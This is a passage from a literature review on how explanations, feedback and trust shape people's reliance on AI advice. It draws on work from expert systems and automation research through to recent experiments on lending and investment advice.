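Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. In studies with explanations, the estimated difference between having feedback and not having it was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. A loan officer might notice, for example, that the system is often wrong when its explanation emphasises an applicant's short time in their job. She could then treat that explanation as a warning sign, even though it does not verify the advice in any single case.

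However, the evidence for this is weak. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, so these studies do not establish that the combination produces synergy. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The studies with feedback may have had better results because of their tasks, participants or AI systems. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues controlled for other study features one at a time, but unrecorded features, or several features together, could still explain it.

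The 24 results with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies. In one of these, Bansal and colleagues found synergy even without explanations, and their choice of cases may have made synergy more likely. To find out whether feedback makes explanations more useful, researchers would need to randomly assign participants to receive explanations, feedback, both or neither.

Feedback is also harder to provide in real lending than in an experiment. Lind's loan would run for five years, so even if the bank approved it, the officer might wait years to learn the outcome. The officer could get feedback sooner by practising on old applications, but only on those the bank had approved.

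## Comparison with earlier research on expert systems, automation and advice-taking

Researchers studied how people respond to machine advice decades before today's AI systems. Developers of expert systems, programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists, wanted to know whether explanations would make users accept a program's conclusions. Automation researchers asked why operators rely too much or too little on autopilots and alarms. Psychologists studying advice between people measured how far someone moves from their own opinion towards an adviser's. Many newer findings confirm the older ones, and where they seem to conflict, researchers often measured different things.

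### "Why" and "how" in expert systems

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised physicians on treating infections by applying rules to their answers to questions about the patient. Physicians could type "why" in reply to a question to see the rule that required the answer, or ask how MYCIN had reached a conclusion to see the rules it had used. The developers hoped that this would make the program transparent and encourage physicians to accept it. Other writers on expert systems also wanted explanations to help users reject wrong recommendations.

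Later researchers called such answers traces, because they follow the program's own steps. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS*, distinguish traces from justifications and strategic explanations. An expert system for lending could have explained Nora Lind's rejection in all three ways:

| Type | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
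| Trace | The steps that led to the conclusion | Ms Lind has been in her job for under 12 months and pays over $800 a month on debts. Under rule 12, such applicants are high-risk. |
| Justification | The theory or causes behind the conclusion | People in new jobs are more likely to lose them, and someone with large debts has little left to cover a loss of income. |
| Strategy | The overall approach to the problem | The system first checks whether the applicant can afford the payments, then whether her income is secure. |

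Feature weights and rules resemble traces, while a written rationale usually reads like a justification. Developers of expert systems could get justifications from the specialists who supplied the rules. A language model that turns Lind's feature weights into prose has no such source, so it generates the causes itself.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested all three types of explanation with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes the most. This fits Miller's view that people want to know the cause behind a generalisation. However, they measured changes in belief, and they describe auditing as a field in which nobody can readily verify conclusions, so an auditor who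 finds a justification convincing may never learn that the conclusion was wrong.

Justifications can also influence unrelated opinions. In the dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, justifications affected users' ratings of how easy the system was to use, although they did not change its actual ease of use. Naveed and colleagues' participants rated different qualities almost identically, so they may have formed a similar overall impression.

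### When people ask for an explanation

Many expert systems gave explanations only on request, so researchers could study when people wanted them. Shirley Gregor and Izak Benbasat's 1999 review of this research concluded that people want explanations when something about the advice seems wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need specific knowledge to continue the task. People do not use explanations that take too much effort to reach, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing them automatically where this would not be obtrusive. The dissertation on expert systems suggests that even a single keystroke may affect whether someone looks at an explanation.

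According to Gönül and colleagues, Mao and Benbasat argued in *The use of explanations in knowledge-based systems* (2000) that people request an explanation as long as its benefit outweighs the mental effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues made nearly the same argument 22 years later and tested it with mazes, varying the effort and the reward.

*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) lists agreement with the system among the factors that might influence whether users look for explanations. Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropout supports this, since participants paid less attention to suggestions that matched their own answers.

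### Forecasts that people would not accept

Users kept ignoring good advice from decision support systems, which calculate advice from a model instead of specialists' rules. This gave designers another reason to want explanations. Gönül and colleagues cite experiments in which students disregarded a system's recommendations even when they were paid for their performance and could see that the system was outperforming them. Companies that used forecasting software often adjusted its forecasts and ended up with worse decisions.

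Gönül and colleagues investigated what makes an explanation persuasive. They gave 116 business students 30 graphs of past data, each with a forecast for the next period and a range that was supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. The accompanying explanations were short or long and worded confidently or cautiously. The students then made their own final forecasts, and the researchers measured acceptance by how little the students changed the system's forecasts. Long explanations and confident ones made students more willing to accept the ranges.

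This measure counts every adjustment as a rejection of advice. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 200 units and a student lowers this to 180. She has improved the forecast if actual sales are 170 and worsened it if they are 210, but her measured acceptance of the advice is the same in both cases. When a system forecasts better than its users, persuading them to follow it improves decisions on average. Bansal and colleagues raised the same objection to experiments in which the AI was more accurate than the people it advised.

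Newer experiments only partly confirm the effects of length and confident wording. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in a language model's answers, but longer reasoning did not increase agreement in Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring task. In Park and colleagues' moral scenarios, a confident tone changed neither agreement nor trust. Differences in the tasks may partly explain these mixed results, since a numerical forecast can reveal a small shift in opinion that a decision to hire or reject someone would not.

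### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Automation researchers treated relying on a machine too much and too little as equally real problems. In an influential 1997 article, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance misuse, as when a crew stops monitoring its autopilot, and insufficient reliance disuse, as when operators switch off a useful alarm because of its false warnings. The terms correspond roughly to overreliance and underreliance. Researchers also use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept an automated system's advice without checking it properly.

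Lee and See recommended calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They described trust as changing with experience and noted that distrust can sustain itself, because an operator who distrusts a system stops using it and so never sees how well it works.

Trust can be well calibrated and still not help a person decide which advice to reject. A loan officer who knows that the bank's system is right 80% of the time may have well-calibrated trust in it but not know which fifth of its recommendations are wrong. Lee and See also wanted trust to vary with the situation, a standard closer to appropriate reliance, but most questionnaires measure trust in a system in general.

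Explaining why a system makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues published three studies in which students used an automated aid to help them judge whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might err. Knowing the reason made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

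A general explanation of a system's mistakes can lead people to excuse them instead of becoming more careful, because they no longer see each mistake as a sign of incompetence. Later experiments had better results when the information concerned a particular case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' warning about an unusual apartment essentially removed the harm from showing the model's formula, and Chen, Liao and colleagues' participants made good use of similar cases that the AI had got wrong. The loan officer can excuse the system's past mistakes if she reads that it sometimes misjudges people in new jobs, but reading that it misjudged the two applicants most like Lind gives her a reason to doubt its advice about Lind.

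### Advice whose reasons are hidden

Research on advice between people offers a reason why explanations should increase acceptance. Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found in 2000 that people give an adviser's opinion less weight than their own. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If so, they should discount advice less when it comes with reasons. Consistent with this, participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment agreed with the language model Theta more often when it explained its answers. But discounting also gives people some protection against wrong advice, and Theta's explanations made participants more likely to accept its wrong answers too.

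People also judge advisers by their record. Gönül and colleagues report from this research that an adviser's reputation forms within a few trials, and that a good reputation is easier to lose than a bad one is to repair. People discount advice less when the adviser has a good reputation.

Algorithms can also lose their reputation quickly, a pattern for which Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues popularised the term algorithm aversion. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ summarises their finding as saying that people often prefer flawed human judgement to an algorithm, particularly after seeing the algorithm make even one mistake. In the researchers' experiments, published in 2015, participants chose whether their earnings would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better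 than the person.

In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. They called this algorithm appreciation, and it seemed to be the opposite of algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues also report appreciation and no aversion in experiments on advice-taking.

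The two results are compatible because the participants were in different situations. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the model make mistakes and then had to choose between it and a person. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and they could combine its advice with their own estimate. Their preference for the algorithm's advice was weaker when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. A loan officer might give a new system too much weight at first, then ignore it after one embarrassing default, even on applications where it is right.

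Task difficulty may also matter. Gönül and colleagues cite a study by Wærn and Ramberg in which people trusted human advisers more than computers on easy tasks, but seemed to trust computers more on hard tasks that they rarely got right themselves.

### People who dislike AI but follow its advice

In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), the psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes tested whether people who prefer human advisers give less weight to advice from AI. In two experiments, 138 and 578 people played an investment game with real money at stake. In each round, participants chose an amount to invest, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change the amount.

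Participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human), but they gave the two kinds of advice about the same weight. Their average weight of advice was 0.43, so they moved a little less than halfway towards the recommended amount. Only participants with strong preferences gave more weight to advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. Participants' stated intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference did.

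Musso and Kappes have since published three experiments with more than 1,250 people, which may include the first two. Antipov (2026) describes the results in a news report, *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Most participants said beforehand that they preferred financial advice from a human, but AI advice influenced their investments about as much as human advice did. In one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less were more likely to prefer a human adviser but were no less influenced by the AI's recommendations. Musso and Kappes think people may dislike AI for reasons that hardly affect how they judge a particular piece of advice.

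Musso and Kappes did not examine whether following the AI's advice was profitable, so their participants' openness to it could have helped or harmed them. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) asked participants to choose between two imaginary index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by more than 20 percentage points when a chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned money for persuading participants were significantly less effective.

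The chatbot influenced participants even though they could have found the better fund by comparing the two, so the chance to check advice does not protect people who don't use it. Knowing about the bank's interest gave participants a reason to check, but it did not reduce the chatbot's influence.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, found that involving a human adviser alongside the AI benefited customers largely because it made the advice more emotionally appealing. A bank that adds a human adviser to satisfy customers or regulators may therefore make customers more likely to accept the advice without making anyone better able to judge it.

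### Transparency, trust and responsibility

Gönül and colleagues mention that people also take advice to share responsibility for a decision, so they can blame the adviser if it turns out badly. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggest that explanations strengthen this motive. When people see how an AI weighs the evidence, they may regard it as the decision-maker and feel less need to check its advice.

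In one study, 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. Of these participants, 102 also saw SHAP feature weights. The AI had been 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until half of its advice was wrong. Participants received no feedback on their answers. On average, wrong advice led them to abandon 0.995 right answers, while right advice led them to correct 0.6 wrong ones, so the AI made their decisions slightly worse.

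Afterwards, participants rated how clearly they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues call the first rating perceived transparency. They estimated how it was related to the number of right answers people gave up:

| Path from perceived transparency to giving up right answers | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
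| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The estimates for trust and responsibility are each the product of two others. For trust, these are the strong relationship between perceived transparency and trust (0.796) and the relationship between trust and giving up right answers (0.265). Among people who rated the AI as equally competent and equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers. But people who found the AI transparent usually also rated it as competent and responsible, and the indirect relationships through trust and responsibility outweighed the direct one. Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations help people examine advice but also make them trust the AI and leave responsibility to it.

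The evidence for this mechanism is weak because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured trust and responsibility after the task, so participants who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent to justify doing so. The explanations also had little effect. They raised perceived transparency by 0.192, which would increase the number of abandoned right answers by only 0.192 × 0.173, or about 0.03, on the same scale. The simple correlation between receiving explanations and abandoning right answers was 0.105, too small to be significant with 200 people.

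Matschak and colleagues also emphasise that trust and responsibility were significantly related to following wrong advice but not to following right advice. Yet the total estimate for perceived transparency was almost the same for correcting wrong answers (0.174) as for giving up right ones (0.173). People who found the AI more transparent seem to have switched answers more often without being better at judging when to switch.

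### How the older and newer findings compare

| Question | Earlier research | Newer experiments | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do explanations raise acceptance? | Yes, among auditors and students making forecasts | Often, especially with written explanations, but not when people saw the formula for apartment prices | Mostly agree |
| Do they help people tell right advice from wrong? | Researchers seldom measured this | Sometimes, for example with similar cases that reveal the AI's mistakes | Change of measure |
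| Does trust predict reliance? | Yes, in research on automation | Moderately in some experiments, but low trust in AI did not reduce its influence on investments | Partly conflict |
| Does seeing errors matter? | Yes, people may come to distrust even a reliable system | Yes, and it can help people recognise wrong advice | Agree that it matters, but differ on the result |

The change of measure affects what counts as success. A researcher who measured only acceptance would recommend an explanation that made people follow more advice without making them more accurate, as happened to the loan officer who judged 100 applications. In the studies Raees and Papangelis examined that did measure appropriate reliance, explanations and other interventions improved it in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

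Gregor and Benbasat concluded that well-designed explanations can improve both performance and learning, but newer meta-analyses have found no significant benefit for decisions on average. One possible reason is that expert systems contained specialists' knowledge, which their explanations could pass on to users, whereas feature weights for a loan application mostly refer to facts that the officer can already see. Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations, which drew on an exercise scientist's choices, also helped people learn, although they did not improve decisions made with the AI's help.

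The findings on trust may conflict because the studies measured different things. Dzindolet and colleagues studied trust in a particular aid that students had watched working, while Musso and Kappes compared people's attitudes towards AI advisers with their response to individual recommendations. Musso and Kappes also assigned the advisers at random, so participants who distrusted AI could not avoid its advice. In daily life, they might have gone to a human instead, as most said they would prefer. Trust may therefore predict whether people consult an AI better than it predicts how they use its advice. A loan officer whose bank displays a recommendation with every application cannot choose whether to receive one.

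People who see a system make errors can either reject it altogether or learn when it is wrong. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book reviews, where people saw the AI make obvious mistakes, more of them said they mostly ignored it. People are more likely to learn when a system is wrong if they can connect its mistakes with a recognisable kind of case. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations combined with outcome feedback can help people make that connection.

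In lending, however, officers see the system's mistakes only on loans that the bank approved. An officer who learned only from these mistakes could become suspicious of the system's approvals but keep trusting rejections like Lind's.
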